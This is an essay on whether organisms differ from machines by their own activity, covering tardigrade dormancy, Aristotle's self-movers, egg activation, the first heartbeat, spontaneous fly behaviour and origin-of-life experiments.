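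The idea is least plausible for an embryo in liquid nitrogen. Chemical reactions slow down exponentially as the temperature falls, at a rate that depends on their activation energy, the energy that molecules need in order to react. Haldrup, in a master's thesis on tardigrades, calculated an activation energy of 50.8 kilojoules per mole for the slowest step in their metabolism. If a reaction in an embryo has about the same activation energy, E, then cooling it from 295 kelvin (22 °C) to the 77 kelvin of liquid nitrogen multiplies its rate by

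exp[−(E/R)(1/77 − 1/295)] ≈ 3 × 10⁻²⁶

where R is the gas constant. A step that took one second at room temperature would take about a billion billion years. This extrapolates far beyond the temperatures at which anyone has measured metabolism, but the answer could be wrong by many powers of ten without leaving the embryo any metabolism worth the name.

Another approach is to ask whether dormant animals age. Vasanthan, Nederveen and Stone (2019), in *Quantum-like decreased embryogenesis time with increased cold exposure time*, describe three models, in which dormant animals stop ageing ("Sleeping Beauty"), age as usual ("Rip van Winkle") or age slowly. Two species of rotifer and one tardigrade fit the Sleeping Beauty model, but one nematode species did not. The rotifers and tardigrade lived for as many active days after drying as animals that had never dried.

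Vasanthan and colleagues tested tardigrade eggs at 0 °C. The eggs normally hatch after four days at 22 °C. Eggs kept cold for 10 days needed three more days of warmth to hatch, those kept cold for 20 days needed two, and those kept cold for 40 days needed one. The simplest explanation is that development had continued slowly in the cold, so an embryo that seems to have stopped may still be developing. But these eggs were wet and only just at freezing point, so they are a poor guide to a dry tun or an embryo in liquid nitrogen.

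Ageing is an imperfect test of metabolism. A metabolic rate one-thousandth of normal would take less than a day off an animal's life over a year of dormancy, which nobody would notice. Deterioration doesn't prove that an animal is metabolising either. In the experiment by Roszkowska and colleagues, the first animal in each group moved within about seven minutes when they wetted the group at once, but took between 33 and 96 minutes when they waited 240 days. The delay probably reflects damage the animals had to repair, and damage builds up in anything exposed to oxygen, living or not. Sørensen-Hygum and colleagues suggest that their dried animals died either because the tuns accumulated damage they couldn't repair while dormant, or because they were still metabolising slightly and ran out of energy.

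For Nicholson, occasional reactions are also not enough, because metabolism has to rebuild the organism as well as release energy. Stray oxidation in a dried cell breaks molecules down without building anything. If only this oxidation continues, the organism isn't maintaining itself, and something else must be keeping its structure stable.

His appeal to equilibrium doesn't help either. A tun in air is fuel surrounded by oxygen, and at true equilibrium most of it would be carbon dioxide and water. It lasts, like a book on a shelf, because the reactions that would produce them are extremely slow. A system can therefore stop without reaching equilibrium, and so without passing the point of no return.

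### What follows if some organisms do stop

Nicholson could reply that a tun isn't alive. It isn't dead in the ordinary sense either, since death is permanent, so some biologists speak of a third state between life and death. Polytechnique Insights' *How to put life on hold… or die temporarily* calls this state a form of temporary death. The reply preserves the link between life and activity, but it also implies that a drop of water turns something lifeless into a living animal. Something outside the animal would then start it from rest, and this kind of external activation was supposed to distinguish machines from organisms.

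Others may conclude that life doesn't require activity, and that a tun is alive because of what it would do if it got wet. This fits how gardeners talk about seeds, which they call dead only when the seeds can no longer germinate. If they are right, Nicholson's principle that activity is necessary for existence is false. But they would have to say which capacities count, because a computer that is off also has the capacity to resume what it does.

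The evidence seems to fit a more modest conclusion best, that Nicholson's principle holds only for active life. Warmth and water allow an organism to repair itself but also to decay, so an organism that is warm and wet has to keep working. The unfed marine tardigrades show what happens when it can't. Drying or deep cooling slows both decay and repair, so the need to work mostly goes away. It eventually returns, because damage still accumulates and only renewed activity can undo it.

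This leaves a real difference between a hamster and a laptop, but it means an organism depends on its own activity only in some circumstances. Most organisms, including hamsters, can't survive the circumstances that would suspend that activity.

### Is an organism a process or a thing?

Nicholson uses the principle to support a larger thesis he shares with John Dupré, that organisms are processes, like streams, and not substances. Philosophers use "substances" to mean things that persist through change, such as stones and tables. Nicholson and Dupré's main evidence is metabolism. They argue that if an organism has to keep exchanging matter to exist, it can't be a thing to which activity is merely added.

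Several critics reply that this doesn't follow even if the facts about metabolism are right. Steward (2020), in *Substances, Agents and Processes*, points out that Aristotle's prime examples of substances were animals, whose matter is always changing, and that he distinguished form from matter partly to allow for this. She sees no reason why an organism can't be a thing sustained by its internal processes. Morgan (2021), in *Are Organisms Substances or Processes?*, examines five traditional accounts of substance and finds that none requires a substance to be static.

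Cryptobiosis gives these critics a further argument. Nicholson says that an organism persists by continuously maintaining its own form, in an uninterrupted sequence of causes. In a fully stopped tun, the form persists but nothing maintains it. Steward's account explains this case more easily. She suggests that an organism remains the same individual if its matter is continuous in space and time and its changes follow a pattern typical of its kind. A tardigrade that dries, lies still for a year and revives meets both conditions, because drying and reviving are typical of its kind.

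A complete stop is just as awkward for some philosophers who believe in substances as it is for those who hold the process view. Peter van Inwagen and Eric Olson think that an organism persists only as long as its life continues, which, as Morgan notes, is strikingly close to the process view. In *Material Beings* (1990), van Inwagen considered a frozen cat and held that its life could continue in small-scale physical processes, such as the movements of its electrons. But electrons also move in a computer that is off, so nobody who wants activity to distinguish organisms from machines can use this answer.

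Austin raises a different objection in *Organisms, Activity, and Being*. He argues that a process view can't say what kind of organism something is without appealing to standing dispositions, such as a turtle's disposition to grow a shell, which it could have even if no shell ever grew. What an organism does would then depend on what it is, whereas Nicholson argues for the reverse. A tun seems a good example of dispositions without activity, since it isn't crawling, feeding or repairing itself but is disposed to do all three if someone adds water.

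Defenders of the process view could answer that processes can pause. A chess game adjourned overnight is still the same game in the morning. This answer is reasonable and may save the thesis that organisms are processes. But the game still exists overnight, when nobody is playing it, so anyone who gives this answer must drop Nicholson's stronger claim that for an organism to stop acting is to stop existing.

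### A dried tardigrade and a computer that is off

A tun and an unplugged computer are both inactive, and both keep most of their structure because solid materials change slowly. The computer stores its files in magnetised or electrically charged spots that hold their state without power. Some organisms seem to solidify in a comparable way. Yeast, several nematodes and the larva of an African midge build up a sugar called trehalose until it makes up about a fifth of their dry weight. The sugar may turn the contents of their cells into a glass or replace the water around proteins and membranes, but Yoshida and Tanaka say it remains controversial whether survival requires either. Tardigrades make little trehalose and rely more on proteins found only in tardigrades, which clump into fibres or gels when concentrated. When researchers suppressed some of these proteins in one species, fewer animals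 revived.

Factory workers and their machines made the materials that protect the computer, while the tardigrade's own cells made the proteins that protect it, along with the rest of its body. Some tardigrades seem to have this protection ready in advance. Sørensen-Hygum and colleagues dried marine tardigrades in about 15 seconds on the tips of hedgehog spines, and half could still revive a day later.

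A dried tardigrade, or tun, and a computer that is off both need something external to restart them, water for the tun and usually a finger on a button for the computer. Neither the water nor the finger supplies the energy, which the tardigrade draws from reserves in its storage cells. Restarting doesn't depend on intention either. A book falling on the button would start the computer just as well as a person who means to, and rain revives a tardigrade with no intention behind it. If needing external activation makes something a machine, a dried tardigrade would also count as a machine.

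After it revives, the tardigrade uses enzymes that it makes itself to repair the DNA and proteins damaged while it was dry, and then looks for food. A computer may check its disk for errors when it starts, but if a component has corroded in storage, someone has to replace it.

A frozen embryo is partly like a self-starting organism and partly like an externally activated computer. Technicians add the antifreeze, top up the liquid nitrogen and decide when to warm it, so for thirty years its survival can depend on a clinic's maintenance as completely as any machine's does. But its own cells built it, and they continue building it once it is warm.

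## Do organisms act without an outside trigger?

A dried tardigrade does nothing until water reaches it. An animal that is awake seems to need no such trigger. It lies still for a while, then gets up and walks. People asked whether something outside the animal causes this long before computers existed. In book VIII of his *Physics*, Aristotle calls animals self-movers, then withdraws much of that claim.

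### Aristotle's self-movers

Aristotle wants to prove that there has always been motion, a word he uses for growth and changes of quality as well as changes of place. In chapter 2 he raises the objection that we are sometimes still and then begin to move, although nothing outside has set us going, which lifeless things never do. If motion can begin in an animal that had none, the objection goes, it could have begun in the same way in the whole universe. Coren (2019), in *Aristotle on Animal Self-Motion*, points out that Aristotle thinks this is the hardest objection he has to meet.

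He replies that the animal was never completely still. Some part of it is always moving, and its surroundings may cause that movement. The surroundings produce many motions in the body, and some of these stir thought or appetite, which then moves the whole animal. This is how sleepers wake, he says, even though they perceive nothing. Chapter 6 adds that animals sleep while they digest, then wake and move once the nourishment has spread through the body, so the source of their movement is "originally derived from outside".

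In chapter 5, Aristotle argues that nothing can move itself as a whole, because that would be like someone teaching and learning the same lesson at the same moment. A self-mover must therefore have one part that moves another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's De Motu Animalium* (2025) explains how he applied this to animals in a separate treatise. An animal perceives something it desires, the perception heats or chills its body, and this change spreads to the limbs. The desired object is usually outside the animal, but strictly speaking, the animal's awareness of it starts the movement.

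Scholars disagree about how much self-motion is left. Ren (2024), in *In Search of the Concept of Life*, thinks that Aristotle looks to nourishment because he can't find a mover among the animal's own parts, and that he never draws a clear boundary between living and non-living things. Coren argues that an animal can move itself while also depending on much that it doesn't control. A duck swimming against the current needs its digestion, its breathing and water to push against, but the current doesn't determine where it goes. Coren's reading seems better, because Aristotle has a test that distinguishes a duck from fire. He says in chapter 4 that a thing that can make itself walk can also make itself stop, whereas fire can only go up.

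Aristotle and Nicholson both hold that an animal is never wholly at rest. Nicholson concludes that this constant activity is the organism's own, while Aristotle traces it back to the surroundings. Part of the disagreement disappears once we separate energy from triggers, which Aristotle's account of food does not distinguish. For example, breakfast supplies the energy for a walk at noon, but it needn't be what makes someone set off then.

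### How a sperm starts an egg

The trigger clearly does come from outside for a mature mammalian egg, which has halted partway through a cell division and normally goes no further until a sperm fuses with it. *Perfect date*, a review of mammalian fertilisation, describes how a wave of calcium then spreads from where the sperm entered to the opposite side of the egg. More waves follow for several hours. The waves release the egg from its halted state, keep other sperm out and start the development of an embryo.

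The sperm brings very little of this with it. According to *Phospholipase Cζ, the Molecular Spark of Fertilization and Male Infertility*, the sperm carries an enzyme that splits a fatty molecule in the egg. One of the fragments opens channels in the egg's internal stores, releasing calcium. Biologists have known since the 1970s that sperm activate eggs by raising their calcium, but nobody identified the enzyme until 2002, as Swann (2022) recounts in *SPERM FACTORS AND EGG ACTIVATION*.

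Triggers other than sperm can also activate an egg. In the late nineteenth century, the physiologist Jacques Loeb put sea urchin eggs in solutions saltier than seawater, and the eggs raised the protective envelope that normally forms after fertilisation. *Modulators of calcium signalling at fertilization* lists the triggers that later researchers found for marine eggs, including electric currents, acids and ultraviolet light. Gregory Pincus activated mammalian eggs with concentrated solutions, acid or heat. In 1910 the French zoologist Eugène Bataillon pricked unfertilised frog eggs with a fine needle, and a few of them grew into tadpoles.

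The natural trigger varies too. *Xenopus*, a common laboratory frog, has no gene for the mammalian enzyme, and *The Xenopus Oocyte System* describes a different chemical route by which its sperm seem to set off the calcium wave. Even in mammals, artificial activation of the egg can replace the enzyme. *Successful Production of Offspring Derived from Phospholipase C Zeta-Deficient Sperm* reports offspring produced this way from sperm that lacked it.

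Since such different triggers lead to much the same response, most of the explanation must lie in the egg. In Aristotle's example, someone who pulls away the pillar under a roof causes it to fall only incidentally, because the roof was already disposed to fall and the pillar was preventing it. A sperm likewise releases a process that the egg was holding back, but it also contributes things that a needle can't. Artificially activated mammalian eggs develop only part of the way, because some genes work only in the copy inherited from the father. Bataillon found that frog eggs rarely divided properly unless the needle also carried in some blood or other cell material.

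An egg is rather like Nicholson's vending machine in that it needs an outside trigger, a sperm instead of a coin. Unlike the machine, it metabolises the whole time, and if no sperm arrives it soon dies, in most mammals within about a day.

### Inheriting a metabolism

The egg is already a living cell before the sperm fertilizes it, and it came from the division of an earlier cell. When a cell divides, each daughter cell receives working enzymes and ribosomes, a membrane with a voltage across it and a supply of fuel. Chemical reactions continue throughout the division, so neither daughter has to start them. In animals, the egg also supplies nearly all the embryo's mitochondria, the structures that extract most of the energy from food.

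Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, point to a similar continuity in the development of minds. Each of us was once an egg cell that seemed to be a matter for chemistry and physics, and embryologists have found no step at which the chemistry suddenly turned into a mind. Aristotle makes part of the same point in chapter 7, where he says that whatever is begotten comes after whatever begot it, and that something else came before the begetter.

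No known organism began life with its metabolism at rest. The first living things must be an exception of some kind, but nobody knows how they began. By contrast, workers assemble all of a computer's parts before any current flows through them. This is a real difference in how the two come to be running, but it doesn't settle whether particular activities inside a living organism need an outside trigger.

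### The first heartbeat

The adult heart beats without an outside trigger. Its rhythm comes from pacemaker cells, which have no stable resting voltage. After each beat, a slow inward flow of charged atoms raises the voltage across the cell's membrane until it reaches a threshold. Calcium channels then open and the voltage rises sharply. Potassium flows out, the voltage falls, and the slow rise begins again. Nerves speed this cycle up or slow it down, but they don't set off individual beats. A transplanted heart keeps beating even though surgeons have cut its nerves.

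An embryo's heart starts beating before it has any specialised pacemaker cells. Jia, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *A bioelectrical phase transition patterns the first vertebrate heartbeats*, recorded this in zebrafish. They made the embryos produce a protein that brightens when calcium rises and filmed up to 18 of them at a time. In 39 embryos, the first beat came on average 20.3 hours after fertilisation, with a standard deviation of only 24 minutes. This first beat usually spread across most of the heart. The next few beats were slow and irregular. Ten minutes after the first beat, the hearts were beating about 7 times a minute, and after two hours about 30 times a minute and more evenly.

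A simple equation reproduced this pattern:

dφ/dt = φ² + I + noise

Here φ represents how excited the heart tissue is, and I is a drive that increases steadily as the embryo develops. While I is negative, φ has a resting value at −√(−I) and a threshold at +√(−I). After a small disturbance φ returns to rest, but a disturbance that pushes it past the threshold makes it shoot upwards, which counts as a beat, and the model then resets it. As I rises towards zero, the resting value and the threshold move closer together, so a smaller disturbance can trigger a beat. When I reaches zero they meet and disappear, and the heart then beats without any disturbance. The first beats come a little before this, when random fluctuations in the tissue are large enough to push φ past the threshold.

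If the model is right, an outside trigger should be able to make the heart beat before it beats by itself. Jia and colleagues tested this by giving embryos a light-sensitive channel and flashing blue light at hearts that weren't yet beating. The hearts became responsive about 90 minutes before their first spontaneous beat. In a single embryo, the share of flashes that produced a beat typically rose from none to nearly all in less than five minutes. The heart didn't need an outside trigger to start beating, though, and the early beats didn't change when it later started by itself.

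No single cell controls the heartbeat at this stage. The beats began at different places in different embryos, mostly in tissue that would become the ventricle rather than among the future pacemaker cells. When the researchers used light to silence that starting point, the rhythm usually slowed and the beats began somewhere else. The cells that fire fastest seem to set the pace for the others. *On the Evolution of the Cardiac Pacemaker* explains that a small group of cells near the point where blood enters the heart later takes over.

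The first heartbeat is one of biology's best examples of a process that starts from inactivity without an outside signal, but it still has causes. When Jia and colleagues suppressed the gene for one type of calcium channel, they detected no beats. The timing of the first beat also depends on 20 hours of earlier development.

### A fly in a white drum

A heart repeats one movement, but the contrast between active organisms and reactive machines is mainly about what whole animals do. In 1937, von Bertalanffy could only speculate about spontaneous behaviour. Maye, Hsieh and colleagues tried to measure it in *Order in Spontaneous Behavior* (2007).

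Researchers glued fruit flies by the head and thorax to small copper hooks and hung them, one at a time, in a plain white drum lit evenly from behind. The flies could beat their wings but couldn't turn, and an instrument measured the twisting force when they tried. For 30 minutes, nothing a fly could see changed, whatever it did. Flies in two comparison groups could rotate the drum by trying to turn. One group had a single black stripe to steer by, and the other had an even pattern of dashes. Each of the three groups had 13 flies.

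The flies in the blank drum kept trying to turn, in short bursts. To test whether these bursts were just noise, Maye and colleagues compared the intervals between them with the output of several random processes.

The simplest random model is a Poisson process, in which events happen at random at a constant average rate. All three groups of flies departed further from ideal randomness than simulated Poisson series (p < 0.03 for each group), and they had too many long intervals for a Poisson process. But a random process whose rate drifts at random can produce long intervals too. To test for this, Maye and colleagues shuffled each fly's intervals, which keeps their lengths but destroys their order. The shuffled series rarely matched the original on a measure of its structure, so the order mattered. In simulated series with a drifting rate, shuffling made no significant difference. The flies'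 intervals were also correlated over long stretches, more strongly than in the most elaborate random model the researchers tried.

Finally, they used part of each record to predict the rest. Nonlinear models, in which small differences can have disproportionate effects, predicted better than linear ones. The improvement was slight for the intervals but much clearer for the raw force measurements. Maye and colleagues concluded that the fly's brain contains an "initiator", a largely deterministic process so unstable that it amplifies tiny differences, making the next turn very hard to predict.

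The experiment has a gap because the researchers didn't control sounds. They reply that any remaining disturbances were far weaker than anything known to make a fly turn, which is plausible. Their interpretation of the statistics is more doubtful. They take noise as a sign that variation comes from outside the fly and nonlinearity as a sign that it comes from within, but noise can also come from random fluctuations in the fly's own neurons. The blank drum is better evidence about where the turns begin than the statistics, which are evidence about how the turns are organised.

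Martin Heisenberg, a German neurobiologist who had studied fruit flies since the 1970s, drew a broader conclusion in a 2009 *Nature* essay, quoted at length on the philosophy website Information Philosopher. He wrote that animals initiate behaviour from their internal states, and that even a bacterium does something similar. *Escherichia coli* tumbles at random intervals without any stimulus, and its senses only adjust the tumbling. He also cited his laboratory's finding that flies in unfamiliar situations can revise what they expect their actions to achieve. In a passage that BioEdge quotes, he concluded that self-initiated action "is not in conflict with physics" and that humans are free to the extent that their behaviour is self-initiated and adaptive.

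Björn Brembs, one of the researchers on the fly experiment, developed the idea further in *Towards a scientific concept of free will as a biological trait* (2010). He calls a behaviour an action, rather than a response, if nobody can find a stimulus that elicits it, or if its timing or size varies so much that "response" is no longer a useful word. He thinks evolution favours such behaviour because predictable animals get eaten. The tentacled snake, for example, startles a fish from one side so that the fish's escape reflex carries it into the snake's mouth. Cockroaches are harder to exploit because they flee a puff of air at an unpredictable angle. Brembs also reports that silencing certain neurons deep in the brains of walking flies removed the characteristic pattern from the timing of their activity, which supports the view that the brain controls the timing.

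Brembs rejects free will as something beyond physics, but wants to keep the term for a biological trait that animals have in different degrees. Others dislike any use of the term. *Fruit Flies, Feeling and Willing* (2018) objects that free will is a feeling we have when we do something deliberately, and that the flies' turns have nothing to do with it. A letter replying to Heisenberg, Nature's *Free will* (2009), warned against linking free will with an absence of determinism. Neither objection affects the narrower claim that flies turn without an outside trigger, which the experiment supports well.

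### Unprompted is not uncaused

Brembs considers an animal the agent of its actions as long as no sufficient cause comes from outside it. Whether an animal meets this condition depends largely on how far back we look. During the half-hour in the drum, nothing outside the fly was enough to make it turn left at a given moment. Over the fly's whole life there were many outside causes, including its food, its parents and the person who glued it in place. Aristotle made the same point about animals that seem to set themselves in motion.

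Brembs adds that we couldn't sensibly credit an organism with its behaviour if we could trace all of it back to the origin of the universe. This is hard to reconcile with his own experiment, because if the initiator were entirely deterministic, the fly's turns would have that kind of history. Brembs answers that quantum chance always contributes something, though he grants that nobody knows how much. Even a large contribution wouldn't obviously help, since a turn that happened by pure chance would be no more the fly's own doing than one that had to happen.

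*There Is No Free Won't*, a study of people deciding whether to hold back an action, suggests that these decisions result at least partly from random background changes in how excitable the cortex is. A decision of this kind has a cause even though nothing outside prompts it.

If "spontaneous" means only that the trigger is inside, many machines are spontaneous. One kind of electronic oscillator is an amplifier that feeds its output back into its own input. Once it has power, it needs no outside pulse to start, because the random motion of electrons in the circuit produces a faint signal, which the amplifier strengthens until the circuit settles into a steady rhythm. The zebrafish heart starts in a similar way, when feedback amplifies a random fluctuation. Another kind of oscillator charges a capacitor up to a threshold, discharges it and begins again, much as a pacemaker cell does. In 1928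 the Dutch engineers Balthasar van der Pol and Jan van der Mark built an electrical model of the heart from oscillators of this kind. Every ordinary computer contains an oscillator, and any timer that wakes an AI agent depends on one.

Machines can be unpredictable too. Brembs himself mentions random-number generators that draw on quantum events such as radioactive decay. *Information Driven Self-Organization of Complex Robotic Behaviors* describes robots that follow deterministic internal laws but vary their behaviour in ways an observer can't trace to a source. Maye and colleagues built a simulated agent that turned left and right with no input. They could adjust it so that its turning looked like a fly's or had a nonlinear pattern like a fly's, but not both at once.

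Someone has to connect an oscillator to its power supply, and an animal has no equivalent moment. But this only explains how the oscillator was turned on, not whether each later pulse needs an outside trigger. Nicholson's description of organisms as active before any stimulus arrives fits these cases well, but an oscillator is a counterexample to his description of machines as inactive until a stimulus arrives.

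Organisms and computers differ more clearly in what the activity does for the system. An adult's heartbeat helps to keep the heart alive, while a quartz crystal's vibrations do nothing to maintain the crystal. The timing of the flies' turns resembles an efficient search for scattered food, so the turns may be useful in a similar way. But even in an organism, spontaneous activity can start before it is useful. Young zebrafish embryos can survive without a heartbeat, and their hearts begin to beat regularly well before they are connected to the circulation and can pump blood.

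## What does the unsolved origin of life show about the difference?

Organisms inherit a running metabolism from their parents, but the first organisms had no parents. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Evolving Story of How Chemistry Became Biology* (2026), the solar system formed about 4.6 billion years ago, and Earth became suitable for life about 300 million years later. Within roughly another 200 million years, a self-maintaining system had arisen from matter that did not maintain itself, and the single-celled ancestor of everything now alive had appeared.

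People once thought that living things regularly formed from nonliving matter, such as maggots from meat and microbes from broth. In the seventeenth century Francesco Redi showed that the maggots come from flies' eggs. Around 1860 Louis Pasteur showed that the microbes are carried into broth on dust. He boiled broth in flasks with long, bent necks, which let air in but trapped dust in the bend, and the broth stayed clear. When he tipped a flask so that the broth touched the dust, the broth soon went cloudy with microbes.

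In *Vitalism and the Cognizing Universe*, Masi writes that Pasteur believed in a "vital action" peculiar to living things, and links him to the thesis that life cannot come from non-living matter even in principle. Pasteur's flask experiments don't support so strong a thesis. They show that microbes don't form in a small amount of boiled broth during an experiment, which is little evidence about what chemistry could produce across a whole planet over 200 million years.

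### A vital force

If chemistry alone could not produce life, something must have been added to it. In 1907 the French philosopher Henri Bergson proposed an *élan vital*, a vital impetus that drives living things to overcome the inertia of matter and produce new forms. The German embryologist Hans Driesch had reached a similar view from experiments. When he separated the first two cells of a sea urchin embryo, each could grow into a complete, small larva. He could think of no machine that would become two whole machines when cut in half, so he inferred a non-material organising principle, which he called entelechy.

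Vitalism would give the contrast with machines something that Nicholson's version lacks, a reason why no machine could ever have an intrinsic impulse. If the impulse is an extra ingredient that matter doesn't contain, then no rearrangement of matter will produce it. (A vitalist would still have to explain why the ingredient enters embryos and never engines.)

The biologist Julian Huxley joked that explaining life by a vital force is like explaining a railway engine by an *élan locomotif*. Masi, who is sympathetic to vitalism, gives three reasons why scientists reject it: no instrument could detect a non-physical force, they prefer not to assume more entities than they need, and they expect to find ordinary explanations eventually. He replies that nobody has disproved vitalism. He also thinks Huxley missed the point, since Bergson was asking where the will to live comes from, not what moves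 the limbs.

Nobody has disproved vitalism, and it is hard to see how anyone could, because a vital force is compatible with any observation. Nobody can use it to predict which mixtures will come to life, or when. Biologists explained Driesch's larvae without it. Each early cell carries the full set of genes and adjusts its development to signals from its neighbours, so a cell that loses its neighbour develops differently. The origin of life remains unexplained, but that is not evidence for a force whose effects nobody can specify.

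### Copying first or metabolism first

In modern cells, DNA specifies the proteins, but cells need proteins to copy DNA. Quanta Magazine's *Did Life Begin in an RNA World?* (2026) describes how the discovery of ribozymes in the 1980s seemed to offer a solution. Ribozymes are strands of RNA that speed up chemical reactions, as protein enzymes do. Since RNA can also carry a genetic sequence, it could once have done the jobs of both DNA and proteins.

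The hypothesis that RNA came first holds, roughly, that chemistry on the early Earth produced nucleotides, the units of RNA, which joined into short random strands. Each strand served as a template on which loose nucleotides lined up and formed a matching strand, slowly and with many mistakes. Eventually one strand happened to be a ribozyme that copied RNA, and copying became faster. On this account, self-maintenance came late. A copying molecule produces others like itself but does nothing to maintain itself. It also copies useless strands nearby, and in a well-stirred mixture these parasites eventually crowd it out. Ribozymes do better when they share a small compartment, because compartments with good copiers grow and divide faster. Natural selection could then have favoured compartments that maintained themselves.

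The metabolism-first hypothesis holds that self-maintenance came before heredity, which would suit philosophers who define life by closure of constraints. Quanta Magazine's *What Is The Metabolism-First Theory for the Origin of Life?* (2026) describes life beginning with self-sustaining cycles of energy-releasing reactions. In one version, metals helped hydrogen and carbon dioxide react to form simple carbon compounds, and further reactions built up in layers around this cycle. The evidence for the hypothesis is thinner, though. Higgs (2026), in *How Strong Is the Case for the RNA World?*, notes that chemists have made individual steps of modern metabolism work without enzymes, but have not found a self-sustaining cycle made only of small molecules.

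Higgs, a physicist who favours RNA, tried to take metabolism-first seriously and ended up with something that combines the two. He asked what kind of reaction could keep a primitive cell active while the same chemicals outside it stayed inert. Suppose the catalysts in the cell make more of themselves from food. Let c be their concentration, a their rate of production and b their rate of loss. If production is proportional to c, then

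dc/dt = ac − bc

When a is greater than b, the smallest trace of catalyst multiplies, in the surrounding water as well as in the cell. When a is smaller, the reaction dies out everywhere. In neither case does the cell differ from its surroundings for long. But if production depends on two catalyst molecules meeting, then

dc/dt = ac² − bc

and there is a threshold at c = b/a. Below it the reaction dies out, and above it the reaction grows until food runs short. A cell can then stay active in a pond that stays inert. Higgs argues that RNA copying without enzymes behaves like this, because strands have to meet. In that case copying RNA would itself be a metabolism.

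The threshold complicates the idea that life is self-starting. A reaction of the second kind can't grow from a trace, so something has to push the concentration above b/a, perhaps a drying pond or a chance fluctuation. If Higgs is right, the property that separates a cell from its surroundings also makes it hard for the cell to start. The first cell would have needed a trigger or luck, and its descendants would have avoided the problem by inheriting a concentration already above the threshold.

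Self-maintenance may also have developed in stages. *A New Study Points to Two Origins of Life on Earth* (Callier, 2026) reports research suggesting that bacteria and archaea, the two oldest branches of life, became free-living cells separately. According to Centrum.cz's *Život na Zemi možná vznikl dvakrát*, Natalie Mrnjavac, William Martin and colleagues in Düsseldorf compared 552 bacterial and 401 archaeal genomes. They concluded that the common ancestor had genes, ribosomes and 166 enzymes for its core metabolism, but that these were not enough for it to live independently. Iron, nickel and other metals in the surrounding rock catalysed the remaining reactions. The bacterial line later gained 89 enzymes and the archaeal line 38, and the two lines often used enzymes with different structures for the same task.

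In Montévil and Mossio's terms, this ancestor relied on constraints it hadn't made, and its descendants gradually replaced them with their own. The inference isn't certain, since lineages can also lose or swap inherited enzymes. Martin's view that only a free-living cell counts as alive is a choice of definition too. But if the history is roughly right, some things were partly self-maintaining for a long period.

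### What chemists can do so far

When RNA is copied, the new strand sticks to its template, and the pair is very hard to separate. Separating pairs only 30 nucleotides long requires temperatures above 90 °C, which break up RNA in the magnesium solutions that ribozymes need. Separated strands also rejoin within minutes, while copying takes hours or days.

In *Trinucleotide substrates under pH–freeze–thaw cycles enable open-ended exponential RNA replication*, Attwater, Augustin and colleagues (2025) got round this problem by supplying nucleotides already joined in threes. These triplets stick to the separated strands and keep them apart, and a ribozyme then joins the triplets into a copy. In each cycle the researchers added acid, heated the tube to 80 °C for two minutes, neutralised the acid with alkali, froze the tube in liquid nitrogen and kept it at −7 °C for about a day. Freezing concentrates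 the RNA in the brine left between the ice crystals.

The copies served as templates in later cycles, so their number grew exponentially. In one run of 40 cycles, three groups of short strands multiplied by between 1.27 and 1.37 per cycle. The fastest rate amounts to about 60,000-fold growth (1.37³⁵) over the last 35 cycles. The researchers diluted the mixture threefold every five cycles, so a strand had to multiply by at least the fifth root of 3, about 1.25, per cycle to avoid disappearing. The slowest group's rate was barely above this minimum.

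The researchers did not test the ribozyme itself this way. It copied a 29-nucleotide piece of itself but never the whole, and they added more of it whenever they diluted the mixture. In their longest run, of 73 cycles, they supplied the ribozyme and all 64 possible triplets but no template. Strands up to 60 nucleotides long still accumulated, many matching parts of the ribozyme.

The following year, *A small polymerase ribozyme that can synthesize itself and its complementary strand* (Gianni, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) described QT45, a ribozyme short enough to copy itself completely. QT45 has 45 nucleotides, while earlier RNA-copying ribozymes had about 150 to 300. The researchers started with about ten trillion random sequences, ran 18 rounds of selection to keep the strands that could copy RNA, and trimmed the selected strand to make QT45.

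To reproduce, QT45 must make its complementary strand and then use that strand as a template for a new QT45. It did both in separate reactions, at −7 °C over 72 days, with yields of 0.24 per cent for the complementary strand and 0.17 per cent for the new QT45. The researchers supplied the templates, the triplets with their chemical energy already attached, and a short primer to start each copy. To make itself, QT45 also needed a ready-made piece of six nucleotides, because it otherwise stuck to the template and blocked copying.

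These yields are far too low to sustain QT45. The tube in which it made itself held ten times as much ribozyme as template, so a yield of 0.17 per cent amounts to about one new QT45 for every 6,000 already there. QT45 has a half-life of about 117 days under the researchers' standard conditions. The salt concentrations were different here, so its losses can only be roughly estimated, but if it decayed at that rate, about a third would fall apart in 72 days, or some 2,000 for each one made.

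Accuracy is a problem too. Gianni and colleagues measured 94.1 per cent accuracy per nucleotide for the complementary strand, or two to three mistakes in 45 nucleotides. They estimate from a model that fewer than 0.5 per cent of a population would still work at that rate, compared with about 12 per cent at the 97.4 per cent accuracy that another ribozyme has achieved. According to Innovate UK's *Scientists’ chemical breakthrough sheds light on origins of life*, the team now wants to join the two reactions into one cycle.

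Higgs rates the evidence on RNA-copying ribozymes "Very Strong" and says that QT45 demonstrates self-replication, which seems generous. The review *Brave new RNA world(s)* calls the result partial self-copying and says that such systems may remain far from open-ended evolution, an assessment that fits the yields better. Higgs acknowledges a larger gap at an earlier stage in the origin of life, since nobody has shown that RNA copying can continue over many generations without enzymes.

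Some chemists have made compartments that come closer to self-maintenance but carry no genes. In a preprint quoted in Science and Culture Today's *The Illusion of Progress in Origin-of-Life Research* (2026), Nayan Chakraborty and Shashi Thutupalli describe hollow microscopic spheres that form in a mixture of formaldehyde with phosphorus, iron and molybdenum salts. The spheres keep consuming the mixture and stay far from equilibrium. They contain smaller spheres that can also grow, though the researchers had to break open some of the larger ones to show this. The outlet, which promotes intelligent design, objects that the mixture is strongly acidic and far more concentrated than any natural one.

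### Beginning without a maker

How a thing began doesn't determine how it is organised now, which is why Nicholson gives little weight to natural origins. It may well be true that life began without a maker and that every artifact has one, but these premises support a difference in kind between organisms and artifacts less than they seem to. Fires started by lightning burn in the same way as fires started by people. Whirlpools also form without a maker, but nobody attributes much inner drive to them.

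Advocates of intelligent design reject the first premise. Science and Culture Today's *Quanta-fying Evidence of Design in Origin-of-Life Experiments* (2026) argues that researchers have to supply so much in these experiments that the results show life needed an intelligent cause. One of its examples is a 2020 experiment on an early metabolic pathway, which started with two energy-rich compounds at concentrations the article considers impossible in nature.

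The complaint about ingredients is partly fair. Both ice experiments depended on purified triplets, and in one, people supplied acid, alkali and liquid nitrogen in every cycle. This limits what the experiments show about the early Earth. But researchers use these shortcuts to get a result within months, so their use doesn't imply that the early Earth needed a chemist.

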